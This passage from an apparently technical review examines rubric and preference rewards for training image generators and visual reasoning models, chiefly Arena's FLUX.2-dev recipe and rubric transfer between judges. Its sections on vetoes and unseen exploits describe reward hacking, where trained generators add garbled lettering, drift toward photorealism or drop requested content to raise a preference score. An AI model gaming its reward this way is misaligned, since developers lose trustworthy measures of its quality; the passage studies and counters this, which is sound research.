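The gains are surprisingly similar, given that AutoRubric needs no stronger VLM and the other two depend on the best models available. The three systems can't be ranked because they use different base models and benchmarks, but there is no sign yet that criteria from stronger models train a better model. This would be easy to test directly, because all three systems use problems from ViRL. A researcher could train the same base model on the same ViRL problems, once with each kind of rubric, and include some problems that the model rarely solves, where rubrics from a stronger model should help most.

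All three graders can check a reading that the rubric mentions, but they can't detect invented details that it doesn't cover. If a solution to the bakery question added that sales peaked on Friday, no criterion would address the claim, and a grader without the image couldn't check it. Pitfall criteria help only with mistakes that Gemini predicted.

None of these systems uses human preferences, whereas people compared outputs for the image rewards and for Proxy-GRM's training pairs. People contribute only indirectly, through the reference answers they wrote for some of the source datasets. Even the labels that trained RLR³'s grader came from other models, so its 95% accuracy on ordinary solutions measures agreement with those models. This is mostly fine for a chart question, since the number of loaves is a matter of fact. But these rubrics reward correct solutions without any evidence about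 which correct solution a reader would find clearer or more useful.

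## Arena's training recipe: rubrics combined with a learned preference score

The rubrics for visual reasoning don't measure what people prefer. Arena's recipe for image generators combines a score learned from millions of human votes with rubrics written for each prompt. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, from October 2026, Yuanhao Ban, I-Hung Hsu and colleagues show why the votes aren't enough on their own. When they trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator with public weights, on a preference score alone, the score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell.

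Arena Intelligence, where most of the team works, runs a website where people enter a prompt, see images from two unnamed generators and vote for the better one. The site ranks the generators by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Ban, Hsu and colleagues entered their trained generators there, so the site's users judged them on their own prompts. ARR, RubricRL and most similar systems have been tested only on benchmarks and by VLM judges.

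### What preference scores leave out

Gemini 3.5 Flash judged quality in that first result by comparing the trained generator's images with the original generator's on 1,000 Arena prompts, in both orders, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The generator trained on a preference model built from Arena's votes reached 50.7% at best, and the one trained on PickScore was below 50% from the first checkpoint. Both trained generators lost more often than they won on faithfulness to the prompt, and they did worse on this as training went on. The Arena-trained generator's images looked at least as good as the original's. It seems to have left out requested content to make images more attractive, which is a different fault from the unrequested person that an HPSv3-trained generator added to the snowball scene.

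An earlier paper from the same group, *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), measured the trade-off in both directions. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its score on a checklist of the prompt's requirements by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8% but did not improve HPSv3 or PickScore.

To fix this, they trained on both kinds of reward. With FLUX.1-dev, combining PickScore and the checklist raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Oddly, the checklist score rose more than it did when training on the checklist alone (6.8%).

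Adding more preference scores doesn't solve the problem. A generator trained on four learned rewards at once beat the original Stable Diffusion in only 38.2% of comparisons, which Ban, Xie and colleagues attribute to a bias toward aesthetics in all four rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that combining several rewards only partly prevents reward hacking.

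### The four rewards

The preference score comes from a VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, with an added layer that outputs one number. It was trained on about 5 million votes that people cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes raised the trained generator's win rate more than adding all the remaining votes did. With the rest of the recipe unchanged, the win rate was 53.7% when the preference model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them.

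The faithfulness reward uses a checklist like RubricRL's, but longer and with questions that depend on one another. Gemini 3 Pro split 10,000 training prompts into 182,000 yes/no questions, about 18 per prompt. Qwen3.6-27B, the judge throughout training, answers them. As in the Davidsonian Scene Graph, it skips questions about missing objects, and here those questions count as "no". The reward is the share of "yes" answers.

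To test how good such a judge is, Ban, Xie and colleagues had a person label 1,810 of these questions. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the person on 93.0% of them and Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9%. However, answering yes to every question would have scored about 70%, and both judges missed between 15% and 19% of the faults the person found.

Nobody has audited the questions, as Ban, Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier paper offers a partial check. Its benchmark, also called Arena-T2I Hard, has 310 real user prompts that average about 430 words, and GPT-5.4 wrote a second set of questions for them. The ranking of 11 image generators hardly changed. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.99 for the generators' averages, but it averaged only 0.67 on individual prompts. Training compares images for the same prompt, so the lower figure matters more here and suggests that the choice of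 questions affects which image gets the larger reward.

A checklist of requested things also fails to penalise additions. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden horse on the table, which presumably made "toys" easier for the judge to recognise. The constraint reward uses another 26,000 questions to check for such additions, for example whether the background is plain or whether the image is free of prominent unrequested objects.

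These questions count only if the prompt is strict. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 3,140 prompts as strict, 4,443 as neutral and 2,405 as open. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "Cat in red moccasins" is open, so the image can include a garden behind the cat. Two of the researchers also labelled 400 prompts, and Gemini agreed with them on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases. Gemini also wrote questions for explicit exclusions in neutral prompts, but the reward formula ignores those questions.

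The last part is a pair of detectors for reward hacking. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a generator on the other three rewards and then looked through 205 of its failures. Two faults kept coming up. The generator added garbled lettering that nobody had asked for, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt named another style, such as a storybook illustration. Each fault got its own question:

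- The text detector looks at one image and asks whether it is free of garbled, misspelt or endlessly repeated lettering. It runs on every image.
- The photorealism detector compares the image with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, in both orders, because drift is hard to recognise in a single image. It runs only if the prompt calls for a non-photographic style.

The drift may come from the votes. Arena reports that about 43% of its image prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic pictures, so a preference model could easily learn that photographic detail tends to win.

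### From four rewards to one update

The rewards have different scales, so the recipe subtracts the batch average from each reward and divides by its standard deviation before adding them. Otherwise, if the preference scores in a batch had a standard deviation of 2 and the faithfulness scores had one of 0.1, a typical difference in preference would count 20 times as much as a typical difference in faithfulness. The method follows *GDPO* (2026), which normalises each reward separately within the group of outputs for a prompt.

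Separate normalisation is sensible, but there is little evidence that it matters. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, a generator trained this way beat one trained on a fixed weighted sum in 51.3% of comparisons, which is close to a tie.

With p, f and c for the normalised preference, faithfulness and constraint scores, the total is

R = p + f + g × c

where g is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 for any other. If a detector finds a fault, it acts as a veto and replaces a positive p with 0. Here is one image with a preference score of 1.5, a faithfulness score of 0.2 and a constraint score of −0.5:

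| Case | Preference | Faithfulness | Constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Strict prompt, with a veto | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Open prompt | 1.5 | 0.2 | not counted | 1.7 |

Passing a detector adds no reward, so the generator can't increase its reward by, for example, leaving out all lettering. A veto also can't lower a preference score that is already low. An image with gibberish on a napkin and a preference score of −0.4 keeps that score.

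The total then has to change the generator. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoid the step probabilities that Flow-GRPO relies on and need only the finished images and their rewards. Arena's recipe uses their method. The generator makes 24 images for a prompt, and each image's total becomes a weight between 0 and 1:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × clip((R − group average) / (5 × batch standard deviation), −1, 1)

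Training then mixes noise into the image and has the generator predict the direction from the clean image to the noise. With the settings that Ban, Hsu and colleagues chose, the loss is

r × (new − true)² + (1 − r) × (2 × old − new − true)²

Here "true" is the actual direction, "old" is the prediction of the generator that made the image, and "new" is the prediction of the generator in training. The expression 2 × old − new is the new prediction reflected to the other side of the old one. Pulling this reflection towards the true direction pushes the new prediction away from it. The loss is smallest when

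new = old + (2r − 1) × (true − old)

If the group average is 0 and the batch's standard deviation is 1, the strict image with a total of 1.2 has r = 0.62. The best new prediction then lies 24% of the way from the old prediction to the true direction, so the generator becomes more likely to make such an image. With the veto, r is 0.47 and the best prediction lies 6% of that distance in the opposite direction, so the generator becomes less likely to make it. Zheng and colleagues found their method 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO.

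The final generator is the average of two generators, one trained without the detectors and one with them. Both keep the original generator's weights frozen and learn a small set of additional weights, so averaging them means adding both sets to the original, each multiplied by one half. Averaging requires no further training.

### Win rates with two judges

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained version of FLUX.2-dev won against the original. "Arena" and "PickScore" refer to the preference score used in training. The run on faithfulness alone used neither, so its results appear twice.

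| Rewards | Arena, judged by Gemini | Arena, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| The same, plus gated constraints | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| The same, plus detectors | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
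| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

The clearest result is that preference and faithfulness work much better together than either does alone. The 36.6% for faithfulness alone raises a concern about methods that train only on a checklist, as RubricRL does, because a generator can learn to meet more of a prompt's requirements and still make pictures that a judge likes less. In the published examples, the generator trained on faithfulness alone washes out detail and drops requested scenery. RubricRL's few criteria for visual quality may partly protect it from this.

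Ban, Hsu and colleagues also trained FLUX.2-dev on DiffusionNFT's reward mixture, which is aimed at benchmarks and combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity with rewards for GenEval and text rendering. The resulting model did badly too, winning 29.0% of comparisons according to Gemini and 39.6% according to GPT-5.4.

The evidence for gated constraints is weaker. With the Arena preference score, they add 5.3 points under Gemini and 0.4 under GPT-5.4. With PickScore, they add 0.4 points under Gemini and 7.4 under GPT-5.4. (The paper's text gives gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points under Gemini, which don't match its table.) All four differences in the table are positive, so the constraints probably help, but it's unclear by how much.

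With the detectors, the win rate falls by 0.7 to 2.6 points in three of the columns and rises by 0.6 points in the fourth. The detectors do seem to change how the generator wins. The share of its wins due to clean lettering rises from 3% to 9%, and the share due to faithfulness rises from 9% to 16%. The paper doesn't report how often garbled text and photographic drift appear with and without the detectors, which would be a more direct measure of their effect.

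Averaging the two generators helps in all four columns. They tend to fail on different prompts. The one without detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 of the 1,000 prompts and the one with detectors on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92. Some of this difference is luck, since a new image for the same prompt can easily turn a loss into a win. As a control, averaging two checkpoints from a single run gave 64.4% with the Arena score and 56.1% with PickScore, as judged by Gemini, so most of the benefit does seem to come from combining different rewards.

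Each of Gemini's figures has a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either way, which accounts only for the choice of prompts. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained each version once, and training again with a different random seed might change the figures by more than that.

They also saved five checkpoints per run and reported the one that did best with Gemini on these same 1,000 prompts, which favours every row to some degree. The detectors may have benefited too. The audit covered 205 failures, almost exactly the number of prompts that the first generator clearly lost, so the team probably designed and tested the detectors on the same prompts.

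A fairer test used 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2 that had played no part in training or checkpoint selection. Gemini's win rates were 60.1% for the averaged generator, 56.3% with gated constraints, 55.6% with preference and faithfulness, 52.7% with preference only and 33.6% with faithfulness only. The order is unchanged, but the gated constraints add only 0.7 points. The researchers point out that these prompts are simpler than Arena's. That could reasonably explain the smaller gain, but a chosen checkpoint would also tend to lose some of its lead on new prompts.

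Money and data seem to be less of an obstacle than one might expect. The averaged generator still reached 61.5% with PickScore, which is public, and 1,000 training prompts that the team plans to release. Using more prompts can even hurt, as a run on 100,000 unfiltered Arena prompts scored 3.6 points lower than one on the 10,000 filtered prompts.

### Gates and vetoes

The next table compares design choices, with the simpler version on the left of each arrow and the recipe's version on the right.

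| Change | Arena, Gemini | Arena, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on every prompt → strict prompts only | 60.5 → 64.2 | 55.6 → 56.1 | 52.0 → 58.1 | 49.9 → 61.1 |
| Detectors on every prompt → only where they apply | 55.9 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 56.7 | 57.0 → 57.1 | 55.2 → 58.5 |
| Detector result as an added reward → as a veto | 52.6 → 63.5 | 47.3 → 56.7 | 41.9 → 57.1 | 41.1 → 58.5 |

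Constraints without the gate can be worse than no constraints. With PickScore, they lower Gemini's figure from 57.7% to 52.0%, and from 55.6% to 49.9% on the 791 outside prompts. In one picture, the ungated constraint removed harmless background details and left a flat white field, which is a likely reason for the drop.

The veto makes the largest difference, between 9.4 and 17.4 points. Ban, Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the veto being one-sided, since an added reward gives the generator a new target to exploit. The size of the added reward's penalty may also contribute. If the team normalised the added reward like the others, and 5% of images failed the detector, each failure would lower the reward by about 4.4 and each pass would raise it by about 0.2. A false alarm would then outweigh almost any preference score, whereas a veto can only cancel what the preference score had added.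 A test with a small, fixed penalty would separate the two explanations. The veto's advantage also holds on the outside prompts, where it won 56.3% and the added reward won 46.7%.

*Arena-T2I Hard* includes a comparison relevant to whether each prompt needs its own rubric. Ban, Xie and colleagues replaced the prompt-specific checklist with 15 general questions, such as whether the key objects are present, and kept PickScore, the judge and the training prompts the same. The resulting generator won 46.6% of comparisons against the one trained with a checklist for each prompt. When they kept the specific questions but ignored the dependencies between them, the win rate was 45.8%. A flat list of specific questions therefore did no better than the general list. The specific questions had an advantage only when an image that lacked an object also lost credit for that object's colour, position and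 number.

### The vote on the leaderboard

These are the Arena scores before and after training, with their intervals:

| Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 |

On the usual scale for such scores, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. For the same FLUX.2-dev generator, Gemini predicted a win rate of 66.0% and GPT-5.4 predicted 57.2%, so the voters' rate fell between the two. The version with gated constraints but no detectors or averaging scored 1190.3, so it achieved most of the improvement.

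The gain is too large to be due to chance, but its size depends on the baseline. The team used its own settings when it reran the original FLUX.2-dev and got 1132.8. Arena (2026) listed the public entry for the same generator at 1150 ± 5 in June, and the gain over that score is 52 points.

Ideogram-4 is a smaller generator, with 9.3 billion parameters, known for its lettering. Training damaged that lettering, so Ban, Hsu and colleagues added another reward. A VLM transcribes the text in the image without seeing the prompt, and the reward depends on how well the transcript matches the words requested in the prompt. They saw no clear reward hacking in this generator and left out the detectors and the averaging.

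Its gain of 20 points corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The small interval on the "before" score suggests that the score comes from the public entry rather than a new run, so a difference in settings like the one for FLUX.2-dev could considerably raise or lower the measured gain.

The VLM judges were less useful for evaluating Ideogram-4. They agreed that training on the Arena preference score alone was harmful, with Gemini giving the generator 26.6% and GPT-5.4 giving it 28.5%. With faithfulness added, they disagreed about whether training had helped, as Gemini gave it 40.1% and GPT-5.4 gave it 57.9%. With gated constraints as well, Gemini gave it 55.3% and GPT-5.4 gave it 62.3%.

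According to the paper, the trained Ideogram-4 was better than every open model on the 4 September leaderboard. That lead was brief. On a later Arena list, an Alibaba model with a research licence scored 1225 ± 6, and by 29 November Arena named Qwen-Image-2.1 the best open model for art prompts. OpenAI's top model, at 1427, would beat the trained Ideogram-4 about three times in four.

Live votes are the strongest evidence for any of these training methods, but they favor generators trained with the Arena preference model, which learned from votes on the same site, by the same sort of people, on the same sort of prompts. The test votes came later, so nobody could have trained on them, but the score still measures how well a generator suits Arena's users. The leaderboard table doesn't show whether the entries used this model or PickScore. Votes on other sites could test whether the results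 hold beyond Arena. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) lists several such sites, including one by Artificial Analysis and one by Alibaba with more than 200 evaluators from different professions.

The leaderboard also doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed, because no version trained on preference alone took part. A high rank doesn't mean that a generator follows its prompts, either. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Recraft V4 ranked 29th on Arena but fourth of 11 generators at meeting the prompt's requirements, while HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th on Arena but tenth at meeting the requirements.

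The best human evidence on how much the rubrics contribute comes from 1,899 votes in that earlier paper, cast by people who could not see the VLM judge's verdicts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore and the checklist won 56.2% of votes against the version trained on PickScore alone, and 55.9% against the original model. With roughly 300 votes per pairing, these margins are only just larger than chance would explain, but they point in the same direction as the judges' verdicts.

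### Exploits that nobody has seen yet

Each detector is a question that checks for a fault somebody has already noticed, so the detectors don't fix the preference model's underlying weakness. Training still pushes the generator towards anything that raises the preference score without triggering a veto. If the generator learned to brighten every sky, for example, neither detector would flag it, because a bright sky is neither garbled text nor a photographic style.

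The faults also depend on the preference model. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) found that training on a different reward model added people to scenes that didn't call for them and shifted images towards an anime style. Arena's photorealism detector fires only when an image looks more photographic than the original generator's, so it would miss the shift towards anime. The constraint questions might catch the extra people, but only on strict prompts. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting among the typical results of training on PickScore or HPS, and neither detector checks for those.

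Some alternatives are more general. Choosing the best of five checkpoints is a form of early stopping, which needs no list of faults. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that early stopping ends training before the collapse without removing its cause. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trains a small reward model to penalise many kinds of visible artefacts. This should cover more faults than two fixed questions, but the model also learns from examples that someone had to collect.

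A developer could repeat Arena's audit after every training run and add a question each time. The two detectors came from one such round on one generator. Ban, Hsu and colleagues don't report a second audit of the generator trained with those detectors, which would reveal any new exploits.

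## Whether criteria transfer between judges, image generators and tasks

Arena's two detectors check for faults that one generator, FLUX.2-dev, developed in training. The team left them out for Ideogram-4, which needed a reward for lettering instead. A rubric would be worth more if a developer could write it once and reuse it elsewhere, which researchers call transfer. The word covers four different claims, and evidence for one says little about the others:

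- A rubric makes a judge more accurate even if that judge had no part in producing it.
- A judge does as well with another model's rubric as with its own.
- A reward that improved one image generator also improves another.
- Criteria for one task, such as generation, also work for another, such as editing.

### How well scalar scores travel

A common argument for rubrics is that scalar reward models learn the tastes of one set of labellers and do badly elsewhere. HPSv3, the usual example, picks the human favourite in 76.9% of HPDv3's test pairs, which come from the same collection as its training data, but in only 60.2% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The table lists this with other results from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*.

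| Model | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 60.2 | −16.7 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 54.7 | −10.6 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 58.6 | −7.0 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 54.0 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no rubric | 67.2 | 57.6 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with ARR rubric | 70.2 | 62.7 | −7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no rubric | 76.6 | 75.1 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with ARR rubric | 78.3 | 78.9 | +0.6 |

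HPSv3's score drops the most from HPDv3 to the second benchmark, but some of that drop must come from the second benchmark having harder pairs. PickScore and ImageReward also score lower there, even though neither was trained on HPDv3. The change in HPSv3's lead over PickScore, from 11.3 points to 1.6, is a fairer measure of how much HPSv3 loses outside its own training collection.

Tian and colleagues also cite EditReward, a scalar model for image editing, which scores 67.2% on the editing pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2 and 56.5% on EditReward-Bench. But two benchmarks have that name. *RubricRM* reports that EditReward scores 78.3% on one and 56.5% on the two-image comparisons in the other, which EditReward's own team built. The lower score that Tian and colleagues cite may therefore come from that team's benchmark.

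ARR's rubric comes from neither benchmark in the table, so it had no advantage on one that it could lose on the other. Kao and colleagues' results are more comparable to HPSv3's, because one of their rubrics comes from HPDv3. When judges see one image at a time and ties get half credit, that rubric adds 8.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 7.6 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 8.6 for Gemini 3 Flash on HPDv3. On Multimodal RewardBench 2 it adds 4.5, 8.5 and 8.7 points for the same judges, so only the smallest, Qwen3-VL-8B, loses much of the benefit.

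Swapping the rubrics between collections also lowers scores modestly. The HPDv3 rubrics score 1.3 to 1.8 points lower than the Pick-a-Pic rubrics on Pick-a-Pic's test pairs, and the Pick-a-Pic rubrics score 2.4 to 3.2 points lower than the HPDv3 rubrics on HPDv3. Rubrics seem to transfer better than scalar scores, partly because they capture less about any one collection.

### A different judge

Qiu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a rubric helps a new judge. They took pairs of answers about images from three benchmarks, collected rubrics for each pair from six sources, and gave each rubric to three judges along with the image, the question and both answers.

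Two of the sources are Qwen models with no extra training, and a third is the reward model UnifiedReward-SFT. The other three are versions of Proxy-GRM: one trained by reinforcement learning without a proxy, one with UnifiedReward-SFT as the proxy, and one with Proxy-SFT. Each cell below gives the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, in that order.

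| Source of the rubrics | Judge: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Judge: Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Judge: UnifiedReward-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.89 / 70.98 / 40.00 | 40.02 / 62.46 / 40.59 | 49.00 / 63.08 / 58.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 41.06 / 71.08 / 41.18 | 43.30 / 72.48 / 42.35 | 51.32 / 65.16 / 60.00 |
| UnifiedReward-SFT | 42.02 / 72.36 / 41.76 | 44.91 / 73.84 / 43.53 | 63.56 / 72.88 / 67.65 |
| Proxy-GRM, no proxy | 52.33 / 79.46 / 71.03 | 66.37 / 80.02 / 70.83 | 67.84 / 82.16 / 75.18 |
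| Proxy-GRM, UnifiedReward-SFT as proxy | 53.87 / 79.82 / 73.79 | 66.63 / 81.02 / 73.10 | 68.60 / 82.92 / 77.06 |
| Proxy-GRM, Proxy-SFT as proxy | 54.13 / 80.00 / 73.79 | 66.80 / 81.14 / 75.17 | 69.86 / 83.14 / 77.65 |

Rubrics from the model trained with Proxy-SFT rank first or tie for first in every comparison. On VL-RewardBench, the Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge scores 36.89% with its own rubrics, 52.33% with rubrics from the version trained without a proxy, and 54.13% with the Proxy-SFT rubrics. The proxy therefore contributes only 1.8 points of the 17.2-point gain. It adds 0.4 points for the 32-billion-parameter judge and 2.0 for UnifiedReward-SFT.

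The proxy adds 0.5 to 1.1 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 2.5 to 4.3 points on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench. The gains on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench are larger, but they amount to only about four to seven pairs per judge.

These gains are small but consistent. Both versions trained with a proxy beat the version trained without one in all 18 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 18 independent comparisons would be, because the three judges receive the same rubrics and every comparison uses the same run trained without a proxy.

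There is also no sign that Proxy-GRM's rubrics suit only the proxy it trained with. UnifiedReward-SFT does slightly better on all three benchmarks with rubrics from the version trained with Proxy-SFT than with rubrics from the version trained with UnifiedReward-SFT itself. If training had tailored the rubrics to the proxy, the opposite should be true.

#### What the judges would do without a rubric

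Qiu and colleagues report a score without a generated rubric for only one judge on one benchmark. That judge, UnifiedReward-SFT, scores 66.10% on VL-RewardBench without one. Its own rubrics lower this to 63.56%, and rubrics from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lower it to 49.00%. Rubrics from Proxy-GRM raise it to 67.84% without a proxy and 69.86% with Proxy-SFT.

The best rubrics therefore improve this judge by 3.8 points, and the proxy provides about half of that gain. Qiu and colleagues list the same 66.10% for UnifiedReward-SFT among other reward models, so it may come from a different prompt, which could easily shift it by a point or two.

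Poor rubrics hurt judges much more than good ones help them. If Qwen's rubrics harm the Qwen judges as much as they harm UnifiedReward-SFT, most of the rise from 36.89% to 52.33% could come from removing a bad rubric. Running the two Qwen judges without any rubric would be an easy way to settle this.

The 7-billion-parameter judge's best result on VL-RewardBench is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, while Proxy-GRM's own verdicts on the same pairs are 75.22% accurate. No judge given Proxy-GRM's rubrics matches Proxy-GRM's accuracy on any of the three benchmarks. A developer who runs Proxy-GRM to get a rubric therefore gets a more accurate verdict by keeping Proxy-GRM's own than by passing the rubric to another judge.

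The gap suggests either that the rubrics don't simply reveal Proxy-GRM's verdict or that the judges often miss it, although the rubrics could still give partial clues to it.

The scores on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench also seem to come from different numbers of pairs. For the two Qwen judges, the percentages with rubrics from the first three sources are consistent with a total of 170 pairs, the full benchmark, while those with Proxy-GRM's rubrics are consistent with 144 or 145. The benchmark has 25 video pairs, so Qiu and colleagues may have left these out of the Proxy-GRM rows. Leaving them out can't explain the whole improvement. Even if the 7-billion-parameter judge had got every video pair wrong with its own rubrics, excluding those pairs would raise its score only from 40.0% to 46.9%, far below the 71.0% with Proxy-GRM's rubrics.

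#### Why weights may not suit a new judge

Transfer is harder for a rubric with learned weights, because the weights depend on how the judge assigns scores. Suppose an AutoRubric-T2I rubric gives lighting a weight of 1.5 and the number of objects a weight of 0.8. One judge scores bakery image A 0.4 higher than image B on lighting and 0.5 lower on the number of loaves. A's weighted score is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 higher than B's, so A wins.

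A second judge gives the same lighting scores but is more confident about the extra loaf, and scores A 0.9 lower than B on that criterion. The sum becomes 0.60 − 0.72 = −0.12, so B wins. The second judge counts better, but the regression fitted the weight of 0.8 to predict people's choices from the first judge's less confident answers. Using the same weight with the second judge gives counting more influence than the training pairs justify.

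The choice of criteria can also depend on the judge. Kao and colleagues' HPDv3 rubric for Qwen3-VL-32B covers malformed hands, the way people grip objects, and watermarks, while the one for Qwen3-VL-8B mentions none of these. Kao and colleagues don't report giving either judge the other's rubric, so it is unclear how much swapping them would reduce accuracy.

Refitting the weights for a new judge would take little compute, since 20 criteria and 256 pairs require only 10,240 yes/no answers. ARR's rubric has no weights to refit, so it is easier to use with another judge, but the relative importance of the criteria then depends on that judge.

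### A different writer

To test how much the source of the rubric matters, Tian and colleagues kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge on HPDv3 and changed only the model that wrote the rubric.

| Model that wrote the rubric | Gemini's accuracy | Gain over no rubric |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2 | 3.3 |

Every rubric helps, including one from a much weaker model. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* describes Qwen's rubric as closing more than half of the gap between no rubric and Gemini's own, but 1.6 out of 3.3 is 48%. Either way, about half of the benefit remains when Qwen writes the rubric instead of Gemini.

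That other half may arise because Gemini writes better criteria than Qwen, or because Gemini applies criteria better when they are in its own words. The test can't separate these explanations, because Gemini is both the strongest writer and the judge. Testing all nine combinations of the three writers and three judges could help. If Gemini's rubric also worked best with Qwen and GPT-5 as judges, the quality of its criteria would be the likelier explanation.

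The differences between each writer and the next are also small, at 0.8 and 0.9 points. ARR's results vary by about that much between experiments, so the ranking is plausible but not established.

Tian and colleagues take the result as evidence that shared biases between writer and judge are not the main reason rubrics help. That inference seems fair but limited. Any large VLM could produce a list of forty general tips on lighting, anatomy and texture, so it would be surprising if only the model that wrote it could use it.

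Developers would probably gain more from transfer in the opposite direction, from a strong writer to a cheap judge, because they need the writer only once but call the judge for every pair of images in training. The ARR experiments with Qwen as the judge don't test this, because none of them uses a rubric written by Gemini. In C2's text-only tests, a strong writer's rubrics did help a weak judge, but they may have revealed the verdict. Giving Qwen a Gemini rubric in ARR would avoid that problem, because ARR uses the same rubric for every pair, so the rubric can't reveal the verdict on a new one.

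Different models write different criteria, even when they explain the same human choices. *RubricRM* used three teacher models, and the average overlap between two rubrics was 61% for Claude and GPT, 54% for Claude and Gemini, and 45% for Gemini and GPT. On average, 91.5% of rubric pairs shared at least one dimension, and the rest shared none.

Kan, Wang and colleagues consider this substantial agreement, given that people can prefer an image for several valid reasons. They didn't check whether a judge would reach the same verdict with each model's rubric. If it would, a developer could choose which model writes the rubrics based on price.

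### A different image generator

Tian and colleagues used their method to train FLUX.1-dev, which only generates images, and BAGEL, which also interprets them. These results use Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Each cell shows the score before training, after training without a rubric, and after training with one.

| Test | FLUX.1-dev | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.66 / 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.87 / 0.92 |
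| DPG-Bench | 83.84 / 85.02 / 85.76 | 85.07 / 86.15 / 86.74 |
| TIIF | 71.09 / 75.69 / 76.85 | 71.50 / 75.41 / 76.85 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 60.97 / 64.76 / 65.89 | 59.91 / 64.62 / 65.92 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.42 / 72.13 / 72.93 | 71.26 / 72.97 / 73.82 |

The pattern for BAGEL is much the same as for FLUX. Most of the improvement comes from training on Gemini's choices, and the rubric adds a little more. The rubric's share of BAGEL's gain ranges from 22% on short UniGenBench++ prompts to 50% on GenEval. With Qwen and GPT-5 as judges, the rubric helps BAGEL on every test too. (Both generators end at exactly 76.85 on TIIF, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

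Only the reward transfers here. BAGEL started from its original weights, generated its own pairs of images and learned from the judge's verdicts on them, so nothing that FLUX had learned about hands or lettering went into BAGEL. FLUX's training produced a small set of additional weights that fit only FLUX's layers, so Tian and colleagues could not have moved them to BAGEL.

The reward probably works for generators other than FLUX, because the judge receives a prompt and two images without being told which generator made them. The rubric was also derived from GPT-4o's images, not from images by FLUX or BAGEL. AutoRubric-T2I similarly trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with criteria derived from human choices between other generators' images.

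A reward can suit one generator better than another, because generators make different mistakes. RubricRL's reward, for example, improved counting in one generator but not in a weaker one. A reward that works for two capable generators may therefore still fail to improve a weaker one.

Tian and colleagues also don't say whether they trained BAGEL with the same rubric text as FLUX. They say they stored one rubric for each task and experimental configuration, so BAGEL may have had its own. If it did, the results show that the method works for both generators, but not that a single set of criteria does.

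RubricRL provides better evidence on whether criteria transfer between generators. Its criteria depend only on the prompt, so a developer can use the same ones with any generator. Feng and colleagues trained four generators, and all four improved.

### A different task

None of the systems in the earlier sections applies criteria from one task unchanged to another. ARR produces separate rubrics for generation and editing. RubricRM trains a separate model for each task and doesn't report results for either model on the other task's pairs.

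#### From generation to editing

Image editing, unlike generation, requires leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Suppose the instruction is to change a bakery's sign from OPEN to CLOSED. One edit changes only the sign, while another also adds golden evening light and moves a loaf. A rubric for generated images could well favour the second edit for its better light, even though the user asked only for the new sign.

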